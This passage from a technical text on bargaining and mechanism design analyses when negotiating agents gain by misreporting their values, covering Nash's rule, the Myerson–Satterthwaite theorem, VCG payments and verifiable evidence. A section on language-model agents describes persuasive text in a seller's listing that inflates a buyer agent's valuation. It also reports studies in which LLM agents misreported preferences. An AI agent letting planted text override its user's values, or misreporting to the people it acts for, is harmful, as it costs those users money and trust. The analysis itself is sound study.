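If each agent had an all-or-nothing goal of filling both of the holes it values, the goals would conflict. The agents could toss a coin to choose a goal and push one tile each, which would give each an expected gain of ½ × 10 − 1 = 4. With graded values, they can fill A and C instead, and each gains 8 − 1 = 7. In *Compromise in negotiation* (1996), agents bargain simultaneously over how far to satisfy each side and over the plan for doing so. The option of a partial result often leaves them better off.

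Graded values also give an agent many more ways to lie. With ten possible final states, an agent in a state-oriented domain can declare 1,023 different goals. An agent in a worth-oriented domain that can give each state a whole-number value from 0 to 10 has about 26 billion possible declarations.

Some of these lies leave the agent's ranking of the final states unchanged. Suppose agent 1 claims that hole A is worth 6 and hole B is worth 4. It still appears to prefer A and B, then A and C, then B and C, but the compromise now looks like a larger sacrifice. The product of the declared gains is largest if the agents fill A and C and agent 2 pushes both tiles, because each agent then appears to gain 6. Agent 1's true gain is 8 instead of 7, and agent 2's is 6.

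### Claiming to be less cautious

An agent's values also determine its attitude to risk, which affects how much it gets under Nash's rule. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the example of a country negotiating to join the European Union. The two sides must agree on a tariff t, between 0 and 1, that the country will charge on imports from the Union. The country wants a high tariff and the Union wants a low one, but both prefer any tariff to a breakdown, which is worth zero to each.

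If the Union values the agreement at 1 − t and the country values it at t, the product t(1 − t) is largest at a tariff of ½. Suppose instead that the country's value is √t. It still prefers higher tariffs, but each increase now matters less to it than the one before. This makes it averse to risk: it would rather have a tariff of ½ for certain than an even chance of 0 or 1. The product √t × (1 − t) is largest when

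(1 − t) / (2√t) = √t,

which gives a tariff of ⅓. The cautious country gets a worse deal because it would give up more to avoid a gamble.

A country whose true value is √t can therefore gain by claiming that its value is t. According to Kıbrıs's *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (2002), Crawford and Varian showed in 1979 that such a claim is a dominant strategy under Nash's rule, meaning it is best whatever the other side declares. Their result assumes that each bargainer's ranking of the outcomes is public and only its attitude to risk is private. Bargainers must also declare concave values, so they can claim to be cautious or neutral about risk but not to enjoy it. Each bargainer then does best to declare the least cautious values that fit its known ranking.

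When the bargainers divide a single good, both declare values proportional to their shares, and each gets half. This is a mild form of misreporting, because none of the good is wasted and a cautious bargainer does better than it would have by telling the truth.

### Two issues

When there is more than one issue, an agent can also lie about which it prefers. Suppose two agents are negotiating over two issues that they can divide in any proportion, such as the hours on two shared machines. Agent 1 gives issue 1 a weight of 60 and issue 2 a weight of 40. Agent 2's weights are 40 and 60. Half of an issue is worth half its weight, and failing to agree is worth zero. If both agents tell the truth, the product rule gives each agent all of its preferred issue, which is worth 60 to it.

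Suppose agent 1 reports weights of 45 and 55. It now claims to prefer issue two, but agent 2 appears to prefer it even more strongly, so agent 1 still keeps the whole of issue one. Write x for agent 1's share of issue two. The declared values are

agent 1: 45 + 55x

agent 2: 60(1 − x).

Their product is

60(45 + 55x)(1 − x) = 60(45 + 10x − 55x²),

which is largest when 10 − 110x = 0, or x = 1/11. With the true weights, the agents get

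agent 1: 60 + 40 × 1/11 = 63.6

agent 2: 60 × 10/11 = 54.5.

Agent 1 appears to have received only 50 because it claims to care less about the issue it won. To compensate, the product rule also gives it part of the other issue.

Agent 2 could lie in the same way by reporting weights of 55 and 45. If both agents lie, each appears to prefer the issue it cares about less, and the rule gives it all of that issue.

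| Agent 1 reports | Agent 2 reports | True value to agent 1 | True value to agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 (true) | 40/60 (true) | 60 | 60 |
| 45/55 | 40/60 (true) | 63.6 | 54.5 |
| 60/40 (true) | 55/45 | 54.5 | 63.6 |
| 45/55 | 55/45 | 40 | 40 |

An agent that expects its partner to tell this lie does better by being honest, which gets it 54.5 rather than 40. In the school run, an agent that expected its partner to lie gained nothing by being honest.

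If agent 1 expects agent 2 to be truthful, it gets more the closer its report comes to agent 2's true weights of 40 and 60. Just short of those weights, it keeps issue one and receives almost a sixth of issue two, for a total of nearly 66.7, while agent 2 gets about 50. If agent 1 goes past them and reports 39 and 61, it appears to value issue two more than agent 2 does, so it gets five-sixths of issue two and none of issue one, for a total of only 33.3.

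A liar therefore needs a good estimate of its partner's weights. Suppose agent 1 thinks its partner's weights are either 40/60 or 48/52. Telling the truth gives agent 1 60 in both cases. Reporting 45/55 gives it 63.6 in the first case, but in the second it gets only 25/26 of issue two, worth 38.5. Agent 1 risks losing 21.5 to gain 3.6, so the lie is worthwhile only if it is more than about 86 percent sure that the weights are 40/60.

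### When both agents choose their lies well

Two agents that anticipate each other's lies need not end up with 40 each. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, studied two agents that divide any number of goods. The agents can report any increasing, concave values, and they submit rules for breaking ties. His result covers a class of bargaining rules that includes Nash's and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

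Sobel compared the results with those of an imaginary market in which the agents have equal budgets and each good has a price. Each agent buys the bundle it likes best, according to its true values, but cannot buy more of a good than exists. If the two purchases exactly use up the goods, the division is a constrained equal-income competitive equilibrium. Sobel proved that every such division is also an equilibrium outcome of the game in which the agents choose what to report.

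In the example with two issues, suppose each issue costs 50 and each agent has a budget of 50. Each agent buys all of its preferred issue and gets 60. Other prices also clear the market. If issue one costs 40 and issue two costs 60, agent 1 buys all of issue one and spends its remaining 10 on a sixth of issue two. Agent 2 spends its 50 on the other five-sixths. Agent 1 gets 66.7 and agent 2 gets 50. If the prices are reversed, agent 1 gets 50 and agent 2 gets 66.7.

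The agents can reach one of these divisions in the reporting game by both reporting the prices as their weights. At prices of 40 and 60, agent 2 reports its true weights and agent 1 reports the same ones. Neither can gain by changing only its own report, because Nash's rule always gives each agent at least half of the most it could get according to its declared values. This follows from the rescaled version in Nash's proof, where each agent gets 1 and no agreement has a total above 2. Agent 1 therefore has to leave agent 2 with at least 50, and it does best by taking issue one and a sixth of issue two. Agent 2 has to leave agent 1 with at least 50 by agent 1's declared weights. These are also agent 2's true weights, so agent 2 can't keep more than 50.

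The outcome also depends on how the agents break ties. If both report 50/50, many divisions look equally good, including one that gives each agent its preferred issue and one that gives each the other issue. Sobel's agents can name the better division. Under Zlotkin and Rosenschein's random tie-breaking, each agent would expect only 50. In this case, agent 1 can avoid the tie by reporting 51/49 instead, so that the rule assigns it issue one and both agents get 60.

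Kıbrıs notes that, unlike in Crawford and Varian's setting, no report is dominant in this game. When both agents report values proportional to their shares of each good and reach an equilibrium, the division always matches one from Sobel's imaginary market. Other equilibria may not be Pareto optimal. The theorem also doesn't show how two agents who lack information about each other would settle on the same weights.

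Kıbrıs extends the analysis to public goods, which everyone can enjoy once someone has paid for them. These are closer to the Tileworld, where one filled hole can benefit both agents. In his model, the agents bargain over how much of the good to produce and how to share the cost. In place of Sobel's market, he uses one where each agent has its own price per unit, set so that all of them want the same amount. He finds that any division this market produces is again an equilibrium of the reporting game.

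For public goods, Kıbrıs proves the converse only under the assumption that every agent prefers having some of both goods to any bundle that lacks one of them. He gives a two-agent example in which, without this assumption, an equilibrium is not Pareto optimal. In ordinary exchange between two agents, the converse holds without the assumption.

### Which values leave nothing to gain by lying

Every state-oriented domain is also worth-oriented, so a rule that fails to keep agents honest about all-or-nothing goals can't keep them honest about every possible worth function. But a designer may know that the agents' values have a particular form, and it is easier to get honest reports of some graded values than of goals.

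An agent has less to gain from misreporting if only the overall scale of its values is private. Suppose everyone knows that agent 1 weighs the two issues 60 to 40, but not whether the whole package is worth $100 or $100,000 to it. Nash's rule ignores the scale of each agent's values, so agent 1 gains nothing by lying about the total. This protection disappears if the agents also have to do work. In the bridge example, the agents measured both worth and effort in minutes, so declaring a lower worth made the same wait look more burdensome.

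Private worth also stops mattering if everyone knows that both agents would accept any cost to achieve their goals. Zlotkin and Rosenschein suggest that such agents should be "tidy", meaning each is willing to do enough of the joint plan that the other is no worse off than it would be alone. At the bridge, each would be willing to go second. The agents can calculate this from public costs, so they toss a fair coin without declaring any worths.

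A designer can also ask for less information. In the example with two issues, the rules could let each agent name only the issue it prefers. If the agents name different issues, each gets the whole of the one it named. If they name the same issue, they split both equally. An agent that gives its preferred issue a weight of a, where a is more than 50, then faces the following choice:

| The partner names | The agent gets by telling the truth | The agent gets by lying |
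|---|---|---|
| The other issue | a | 50 |
| The same issue | 50 | 100 − a |

Telling the truth is better in both rows, so it is a dominant strategy. With the original weights of 60/40 and 40/60, the agents still get 60 each. But the rule doesn't account for how strongly an agent prefers an issue. If the weights are 90/10 and 60/40, both agents name issue one and each gets 50. With full and truthful reports, Nash's rule would have given agent 1 five-sixths of issue one, worth 75, and agent 2 would still have received 50.

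Honesty is also possible without payments in some richer settings. *Agent Negotiation* (Matskin, 2015) notes that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply to some restricted sets of preferences, which allow rules that are neither dictatorial nor open to manipulation.

Suppose Ana's and Ben's agents are choosing a time for a meeting, and each user likes a time less the further it is from their ideal, whether earlier or later. Each agent reports an ideal time, and the rule picks the middle of three times, which are the two reports and noon. If Ana's ideal is 10 a.m. and Ben's is 3 p.m., they meet at noon. Ana's agent can't make the meeting earlier by reporting 8 a.m., and reporting a time after noon would only make it later. If the ideals are 2 p.m. and 4 p.m., they meet at 2 p.m., and Ben's agent can't make the meeting later by reporting 6 p.m. Reporting the true ideal is a dominant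 strategy for each agent, and when both do so, no other time would be better for one user without being worse for the other.

The guarantee depends on each user having only one favorite time. Suppose Ben's best time is 4 p.m., but he would also be happy to meet early in the morning and dislikes meeting at midday. If Ana's ideal is 10 a.m., an honest report from Ben's agent leads to a meeting at noon. If the agent reports 9 a.m. instead, the meeting is at 10 a.m., which Ben prefers to noon.

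Payments like those in the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves scheme work for a much wider range of values, if the agents can measure them in money. In an example from Matskin, a group decides whether to build a shared swimming pool, and any member whose report changes the decision pays a tax equal to the loss this causes the others. Honesty is then a dominant strategy if a member's value for the pool does not depend on how much money the member has, and if the member does not care how the others divide their payments. The first condition might fail if richer members value the pool more because they have more free time to swim. Even when both conditions hold, members can gain by coordinating their lies, and the group may collect more in tax than it needs. Zlotkin and Rosenschein point out that this extra money has to leave the group, so it is wasted.

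## Bargaining over a price: what payments can and cannot fix

In a sale, the agents can use the price to share the gain, so they don't need a lottery. The most common case has one buyer, one seller and one item. Each agent knows its own user's reservation price but not the other user's. The buyer's reservation price is the most they would pay, and the seller's is the least they would accept. If the buyer's is higher, the two should trade, and the difference is the gain they share.

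### Splitting the difference

Suppose the agents follow the rule from the earlier haggling example. Both name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint.

Suppose the buyer's and seller's reservation prices are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If the buyer's agent is honest, a seller's agent with a reservation price of 0.4 can expect a gain of 0.09 by being honest too. If it names 0.6 instead, it loses the sale to any buyer with a reservation price between 0.4 and 0.6, but it would have gained at most 0.1 from any of those sales. Buyers above 0.6 each pay 0.1 more. Its expected gain rises by a third, to 0.12. The best exaggeration raises the expected gain by a third whatever the seller's reservation price, and the buyer's agent has the same reason to understate.

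Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, studied what happens when both agents expect the other to shade its price. With these values, the game has an equilibrium in which

the seller names ⅔c + ¼

the buyer names ⅔v + 1/12.

We can check the seller's rule. If the buyer follows its own rule, its price is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1/12 and 3/4. A seller that names a price a within this range therefore sells with probability 3/2 × (3/4 − a). When it sells, the average price is ¾a + 3/16. Its expected gain is

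3/2 × (3/4 − a) × (¾a + 3/16 − c),

which is largest when a = ⅔c + ¼.

A seller with a reservation price of 0.3 names 0.45, and a buyer with a value of 0.9 names about 0.68. They trade at about 0.57. If the buyer's value is only 0.5, it names about 0.42 and there is no sale, although trading would have produced a gain of 0.2. (A seller with a reservation price above 3/4 names less than that price, but this does no harm because no buyer names more than 3/4.)

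Under these two rules, the agents trade only when v exceeds c by at least ¼. If they traded whenever v exceeded c, the expected gain would be 1/6. The equilibrium gives them 9/64, or about 84 percent of that. The game also has worse equilibria. In one, the seller always names 1 and the buyer always names 0, so they never trade, and neither can gain by changing only its own price.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

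Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that other rules cannot eliminate the loss. They assume that the two reservation prices are private and independent, and that each could lie anywhere in a known range. Their theorem states that no bargaining rules have an equilibrium in which all of the following hold:

- The two ranges overlap, so the agents don't know in advance whether trade is worthwhile.
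- Participation is voluntary, so an agent that knows its own reservation price never expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody outside the sale subsidizes it, so the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays.
- The outcome is efficient, meaning the item changes hands whenever v is greater than c and never when it is less.

By the revelation principle, we only need to consider rules under which both agents report truthfully. If the rules are efficient and values are uniform between 0 and 1, a buyer with value v trades with probability v. A buyer whose value is higher by a small amount e could report v instead. It would trade as often and pay the same as a buyer whose value really was v, but it would value the item at e more, so its expected gain would be v × e higher. To keep it honest, the rules must let it expect at least that much more from reporting truthfully.

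Adding up these increments from a value of 0 shows that a buyer with value v must expect to gain at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. By the same argument, a seller with cost c must expect to gain at least (1 − c)²/2, which also averages 1/6. Honesty therefore requires a total gain of at least 1/3 on average, but trade creates only 1/6, so the other 1/6 would have to come from outside.

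For other distributions, the shortfall is

∫ F(t)(1 − G(t)) dt

over the overlap between the two ranges. F(t) is the chance that the seller's reservation price is below t, and 1 − G(t) is the chance that the buyer's is above it.

The theorem covers haggling over many rounds as well as single offers. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) explains that a delay reduces the value of a trade in the same way as a lower probability of trading, provided both sides discount the future at the same rate.

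Myerson and Satterthwaite also proved that no procedure with voluntary participation and no subsidy can beat 9/64 in the uniform case. Splitting the difference is therefore as good as any such procedure if the agents play the equilibrium above, but they have to walk away from some profitable trades. Each agent's price reveals its reservation price to anyone who knows the bidding rules. Ausubel and colleagues calculate that with probability 7/32, the two prices reveal a gain that is positive but too small for a sale. Both agents would then want to reopen the negotiation, but if they expected to do so, they would bid differently in the first place.

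### Giving up one condition at a time

An outside subsidy makes honesty and efficiency compatible. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves scheme, if the buyer declares $100 and the seller declares $60, the buyer pays $60 and the seller receives $100. Each agent's report affects whether the sale takes place but not the price that agent pays or receives, so honesty is a dominant strategy. An outsider has to supply the $40 difference, which is the entire gain from the trade. In the uniform case, the average subsidy is 1/6, which equals the shortfall in the theorem. The two agents could exploit the outsider together. If the buyer declared $1,000 and the seller declared $0, the buyer would pay nothing and the seller would receive $1,000.

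Entry fees could replace the subsidy if participation were compulsory. In the uniform case, a fee of 1/12 from each agent would cover the average subsidy. But a buyer with a value below about 0.41 expects to gain less than the fee, so it would stay out if it could. Two companies might accept such fees in a long-term contract signed before they know their reservation prices for each sale. At that point, each would expect to gain 1/12 per negotiation after paying the fee. The contract works only if neither company can withdraw from a sale once it knows its reservation price.

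If the ranges don't overlap, the problem disappears. When every possible seller would accept $40 and every possible buyer would pay $60, the agents can always trade at $50 without reporting anything. A small overlap usually causes only a small loss. Suppose the seller's reservation price is uniform between 0 and 1 and the buyer's is uniform between 0.9 and 1.9. A fixed price of 0.95 loses about 5 percent of the possible gain.

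The theorem also requires values to be spread throughout their ranges. In a counterexample from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's reservation price is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. The ranges overlap, but a fixed price of 2 is efficient because trade is worthwhile only when the seller's reservation price is 1 and the buyer's is 3.

The remaining option is to accept some inefficiency in return for honesty. With a fixed price of ½ in the uniform case, each agent says whether it wants to trade, and neither can gain by lying. The agents trade a quarter of the time, and their expected combined gain is 1/8, or 75 percent of the maximum. A seller at 0.49 and a buyer at 0.51 trade for a gain of only 0.02, while a seller at 0.6 and a buyer at 0.9 miss a trade that would gain 0.3.

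When the seller sets the price, as in ordinary retail, the buyer has no reason to misreport, but a seller with a reservation price of c does best to ask for (1 + c)/2. The expected total gain is again 1/8. The seller gets two-thirds of it, while a fixed price of 1/2 would divide it equally.

A marketplace that controls all communication between the agents might restrict trade further. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that a broker maximizes its own profit by allowing a sale only when v exceeds c by at least ½. It charges the buyer c + ½ and pays the seller v − ½. Both agents do best by reporting truthfully, but the expected gain from trade falls to 1/12, and the broker keeps half of it.

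| Rules | When the agents trade | Expected gain | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments | v is greater than c | 1/6, with a subsidy of 1/6 | 100% |
| Splitting the difference | v exceeds c by at least ¼ | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed price of ½ | c is below ½ and v is above it | 1/8 | 75% |
| Seller sets the price | v is at least (1 + c)/2 | 1/8 | 75% |
| Profit-maximizing broker | v exceeds c by at least ½ | 1/12, half of it for the broker | 50% |

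By the revelation principle, a trusted program could use truthful reports to make the same trades that splitting the difference produces when both sides misreport. It would arrange a sale whenever the buyer's value v exceeded the seller's cost c by at least ¼, at a price of (v + c + ½)/3.

### Assumptions about values, money and ownership

The theorem assumes the two reservation prices are independent. Efficient trade may be possible if they are correlated, as they might be when both depend on the same market conditions. The theorem also assumes that agents are indifferent to risk and that an extra dollar is worth the same to them however much they have. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, find that for goods people want more of as they become richer, efficient trade is possible if the agents' preferences are not too sensitive to their private information.

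The initial split of ownership also matters. Ausubel and colleagues describe a result by Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer about partners who each own part of an asset. If two partners have uniformly distributed values and neither owns more than about 79 percent, they can always transfer the whole asset to the one who values it more, without a subsidy. A partner doesn't know in advance whether it will buy or sell, so if it exaggerates its value it may end up buying at a high price, and if it understates its value it may end up selling at a low one. In an ordinary sale, the agents know their roles, so the buyer knows it can gain by understating its value and the seller by exaggerating.

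Private information about quality can make trade even harder. Suppose a used car's value to its owner is uniform between 0 and 1, and only the owner knows it. The car is always worth 50 percent more to the buyer. At any price p up to 1, only owners who value their cars below p will sell. Those cars are worth p/2 on average to their owners and ¾p to the buyer, who would lose money by paying p. Ausubel and colleagues show that in this example no rules can produce any trade if participation is voluntary and no one subsidizes it. Efficient trade requires the car to be worth at least twice as much to the buyer as to the owner.

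### More than one seller

Competition can make sellers honest without an outside subsidy. In the earlier telephone example, MCI would take a call for as little as 18 cents a minute, AT&T for 20 and Sprint for 23. Under Vickrey's second-price rule, the lowest bidder wins but receives the second-lowest bid. If all three bid honestly, MCI wins and receives 20 cents a minute.

MCI's bid affects whether it wins but not what it is paid. If it asked for 21 cents, it would lose the call and a profit of 2 cents a minute. If it asked for 17, it would still receive 20. AT&T could win by asking for 17, but it would receive MCI's bid of 18 for a call that costs it 20. To get honest bids, the customer pays 2 cents a minute more than MCI's minimum.

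The theorem does not apply to the example because the example assumes that the customer will make the call at any of these prices. Suppose the customer would pay at most 19 cents. The call is still worth making, because MCI would carry it for 18, but the second-lowest bid, 20, is too much. The customer's telephone could announce a limit before the bids arrive, and pay the winner that limit if the second-lowest bid is higher. If it honestly announced 19, MCI would carry the call for 19. But the telephone would have a reason to announce less, and if it announced less than 18, there would be no call.

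If the carriers' costs are uniform between 0 and 1, a customer with value v does best to announce a limit of v/2, however many carriers there are. But the harm falls quickly as the number of carriers grows. For a customer with a value of 1, the probability that every carrier's cost exceeds the limit is 25 percent with two carriers, about 3 percent with five and 0.1 percent with ten. The harm never disappears completely. Ausubel and colleagues note that fully efficient trade remains impossible when one seller with a private reservation price faces any number of buyers.

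Competition on both sides helps more. Satterthwaite and Williams (1989), in *The Rate of Convergence to Efficiency in the Buyer's Bid Double Auction*, explain that traders misrepresent their preferences to influence the market price. The more traders there are, the less influence each one has. Ausubel and colleagues report that with m buyers and m sellers trading at a market-clearing price, misreports shrink at least as fast as 1/m and the inefficiency at least as fast as 1/m². In a large market, doubling the traders on each side halves the bound on misreporting and cuts the bound on inefficiency to a quarter.

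### Why lotteries can work in task domains

Agents sharing tasks sometimes have no incentive to lie, even though they pay each other nothing. Yet under Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, even payments can't guarantee honest and efficient trade. Lotteries don't explain why the results differ, because the theorem already covers rules that transfer the item with any probability.

In a subadditive task domain, by contrast, everyone knows before the declarations that some all-or-nothing deal will leave neither agent worse off. The declarations determine how the agents share the work, but not whether they should cooperate. This resembles a sale in which every possible buyer values the item more than every possible seller does. The lottery also serves the purpose of money, because changing its weights moves expected work from one agent to the other.

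A false declaration also has different consequences in bargaining over a price than in negotiating over deliveries. A seller that overstates its reservation price risks losing the sale, but if the sale goes ahead, the seller has nothing further to do. An agent that hides a delivery may have to make that delivery itself, and an agent that invents one may have to produce it.

These differences don't guarantee honesty in every task domain, as the example with four faxes showed.

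The theorem does apply to lotteries when the agents don't know whether cooperation is worthwhile. At the narrow bridge, getting both agents across takes 6 minutes in total, and the agents' worths, w₁ and w₂, are private. Suppose either both cross or neither does. Agent 1 is like a buyer that would spend up to w₁ minutes, and agent 2 is like a seller that needs agent 1 to spend at least 6 − w₂. If both worths are uniform between 2 and 4 minutes, this is the uniform sale with every number doubled and then increased by 2. No voluntary lottery can make them cross exactly when their combined worth exceeds 6 minutes. The best rules let them cross only when their combined worth is at least 6½ minutes.

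### Agents whose values depend on the prompt

Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments assume that each agent has a definite value for every outcome. A language model may value the same outcomes differently depending on its prompt (its instructions and context). Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argues that the payments therefore fail for such agents. The paper's theorem covers two or more agents whose ranking of outcomes can reverse when the prompt changes. It states that there is always some assignment of prompts under which honesty is not a dominant strategy for at least one agent.

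In Guo's proof, an agent has one actual prompt, and so one set of values, but it reports the values it would have had under another prompt. This is an ordinary misreport. The standard guarantee covers every false report, wherever the agent got the numbers, so if the proof were valid, it would also show that the payments fail for agents with fixed values.

The proof finds a profitable lie because of a sign error. Guo calculates how much better off the other agents are under the chosen outcome than they would have been without a given agent. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves scheme adds this amount to that agent's utility, but Guo subtracts it, which rewards the agent for harming the others instead of charging it for the harm.

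For example, suppose two shops have to share a delivery, either in the morning or in the evening. Their agents value the two times as follows:

| | Morning | Evening |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 under its actual prompt | 3 | 1 |
| Agent 1 under another prompt | 0 | 4 |
| Agent 2 | 5 | 2 |

If both agents are honest, the delivery comes in the morning. Agent 2 would have chosen the morning anyway, so agent 1 pays nothing and gains 3. If agent 1 instead reports the values from the other prompt, the evening appears better by 6 to 5. Agent 2 loses 3 from the change, so agent 1 has to pay 3 for a delivery time worth only 1 to it and ends up with −2. If the sign of the payment were reversed, agent 1 would receive 3 and end up with 4, and lying would appear to benefit it.

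With the correct sign, the usual argument for honesty under these payments still holds. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the mechanism fails, even for agents whose values differ from one prompt to another.

The assumption of fixed values can still fail in practice. If agent 1's prompt changed after it reported its values, it might prefer the evening by the time the delivery arrived, and a report that was true when made would now be false. The standard guarantee doesn't apply until someone specifies whether the agent's earlier or later values should count.

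For a commercial agent, the natural values to use are the user's own. If those values are fixed, writing the prompt is a way of reporting them. Under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments, the user does best with a prompt that makes the agent bid the user's true values. The remaining risk is that the model misinterprets the prompt or that someone else alters it. Suppose a user values an item at $80, but persuasive text in the seller's listing leads the user's agent to value it at $100. If the next-highest bid in a second-price auction is $90, the agent wins and pays $90, so the user loses $10. The auction's incentives don't prevent this loss, because the agent bid what it now values the item at.

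Guo recommends "obviously strategy-proof" mechanisms, in which, at each step, the worst result of being honest is at least as good as the best result of deviating. In an auction with a rising price, for example, a bidder can see that it should stay in until the price reaches its value. This may help a model that reasons poorly about other bidders. But Guo's bound on how often agents would deviate is useful only if prompt changes shift their values by much less than the advantage of honesty, so this remedy also needs fairly stable values.

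Language models may not bid honestly even when it is in their interest. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) found a strong tendency towards honesty under rules that reward it, though the strength varied with the model and the prompt. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) found that honesty in a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction depended on the model. In *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), all four families of models misreported their preferences under a standard procedure for matching students to schools, although students can't gain by lying under it. A model that misreports in such a setting is making a mistake, and changing the payments may not correct it.

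## Reports that can be checked: evidence, penalties and reputation

A penalty can deter an agent from declaring a phantom task, because its partner may ask for the task and expose the lie. Zlotkin and Rosenschein don't calculate how severe the penalty has to be.

### The smallest penalty that works

Suppose a lie gains an agent g, and the other side detects it with probability q. If a detected liar pays a fine F but keeps its gain, lying is worth g − qF on average. The fine therefore has to be more than

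g / q.

If the other side can also cancel the deal, the liar keeps g only when nobody detects the lie. Lying is then worth (1 − q)g − qF, so the fine has to be more than

g(1 − q) / q,

which is smaller than the first figure by exactly g.

For example, a supplier's agent might claim to have goods in stock that it would have to order. The claim wins it a rush order worth $100, and buyers discover the truth one time in ten. A fine of just over $1,000 would deter the lie, or just over $900 if the buyer could also cancel. If buyers discovered the truth half the time, a fine of just over $200 would be enough, or just over $100 with cancellation.

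The supplier may not be able to pay that much. If it can lose only the order and a $500 deposit, buyers have to discover the lie more than one time in six.

Large fines also cause harm if the check makes mistakes. Suppose 1 percent of honest stock claims fail the check, and the supplier keeps the order either way. A liar is then only nine percentage points more likely to be fined than an honest supplier, so the fine has to rise to about $1,111. An honest supplier then pays an average of about $11 per order in fines, and will turn down any order worth less than that.

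A penalty can't deter a lie that has no chance of being detected. It therefore doesn't help against a hidden letter, because a postman can show the letters it has but can't prove that it has no others.

### Evidence that works in one direction

In *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, Ball and Kattwinkel (2025) build this limitation into a general model of imperfect checks. Each participant's chance of passing a test depends on its private information, and anyone can fail on purpose. They cite Roger Myerson's example of a piano audition, where a good pianist can play badly but a bad one can't play well.

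Much of the evidence in a negotiation likewise lets an agent show less than it has, but not more. For example, a buyer with $100 in the bank can show only $60 of it but can't show more than $100. A bank statement therefore stops a buyer from exaggerating its funds but not from understating them, which is usually what a buyer haggling over a price wants to do.

Evidence helps a seller more when buyers have to prove that they qualify for a low price. Suppose a program is worth $40 to students and $100 to professionals, and half the buyers are students. Without a check, the seller does best to charge $100 and sell only to professionals, which earns an average of $50 per buyer. Now suppose the seller checks anyone who claims to be a student and refuses to sell to those who fail. Students always pass, and professionals pass one time in ten. A professional who lies gains 0.1 × (100 − 40) = $6 on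 average, so the seller can charge professionals up to $94 and students $40, earning an average of $67 per buyer. Liars pay no fine, but they risk losing the purchase. As the check improves, the price for professionals approaches $100 and the seller takes nearly all the gain from trade.

The best rules sometimes make an honest participant exaggerate. Suppose a shipper wants to hire any haulier with at least two trucks. Three hauliers apply, with one, two and three trucks, and each can borrow one more for the inspection. If the shipper asks to see two trucks, the smallest firm can pass by borrowing one. If it asks to see three, only the two qualified firms can pass, but the one with two trucks has to borrow a third.

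This example has the same logic as one in Green and Laffont's *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (1986). In their model, the reports a participant can make depend on the truth about it. The revelation principle, which lets theorists consider only truthful reports, can then fail. It holds under their "nested range" condition, which says that if A can pass as B, and B can pass as C, then A can pass as C. The hauliers break this condition because the smallest firm can pass as the middle one, and the middle one as the largest, but the smallest can't pass as the largest.

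In *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, Strausz (2017) restores the principle by treating the claim and the evidence separately. The shipper could ask each haulier how many trucks it owns, then ask any firm that claims two or more to show three. The middle firm can now answer truthfully and borrow a truck for the inspection, as the shipper expects. The smallest firm could claim two trucks but couldn't show three.

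Singh and Wittman (2001) find that partial verification may also make efficient trade possible where it would otherwise fail because both reservation prices are private. In the simplest case, the seller can prove its exact cost, and the rules set the price equal to that cost. The buyer has no reason to lie because its report doesn't affect the price, and the two trade whenever the item is worth more to the buyer than to the seller. However, the seller gains nothing, and the proof has to rule out an exaggerated cost. An invoice wouldn't be enough if the supplier later paid the seller a rebate.

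### When silence gives the answer away

An agent that can prove a fact may prefer to withhold it. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that this often fails, because the other side draws a conclusion from the silence.

Suppose sellers have goods of quality 1 to 5, each level equally likely, and can prove the quality at no cost. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would expect a quality of 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 would do better to reveal it. Buyers would then expect silent sellers to have a 2 on average, so those with a 3 would reveal it too. The average would fall to 1.5, and sellers with a 2 would reveal theirs. Only sellers with a 1 would stay silent, and buyers would infer that quality from their silence. Economists call this process unravelling.

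*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested the argument on 324 people. In each of 45 rounds, one player saw a number from 1 to 5 and either revealed it truthfully or said nothing. The other player then guessed the number. The first player earned more from a high guess, and the second earned more from an accurate one. About 95 percent of players with a 4 or a 5 revealed it, but most players with a 2 kept quiet. Keeping quiet earned them more, because the guessers overestimated the hidden numbers. Play reached the predicted result only when the players switched roles and learned the true number after every round. Telling them late in the session how often people revealed each number didn't have the same effect. A buyer's agent that makes only one purchase gets even less feedback.

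A seller can also gain by staying silent even when the buyer reasons perfectly. Suppose only half the sellers have had their goods inspected, and buyers can't tell which, so a silent seller may have bad results or none. If sellers with a 1 or a 2 hide their results, buyers should expect a silent seller's quality to be about 2.6, which means a seller with a 2 gains by hiding it. Sellers with a 3 or more reveal their results, and the unravelling goes no further.

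Unravelling can also fail because a sender does not know which facts its audience would welcome, as *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes. For example, a supplier might not know whether a customer would take its large order book as a sign of quality or of likely delays.

A buyer haggling over a price gains by showing that it can't pay much. If buyers with low limits could prove them, a seller would assume that a silent buyer was rich and charge it more. But evidence of funds shows only that a buyer has at least a certain amount. Buyers with low limits, who would otherwise disclose first, therefore can't prove them, and silence doesn't mark a buyer as rich.

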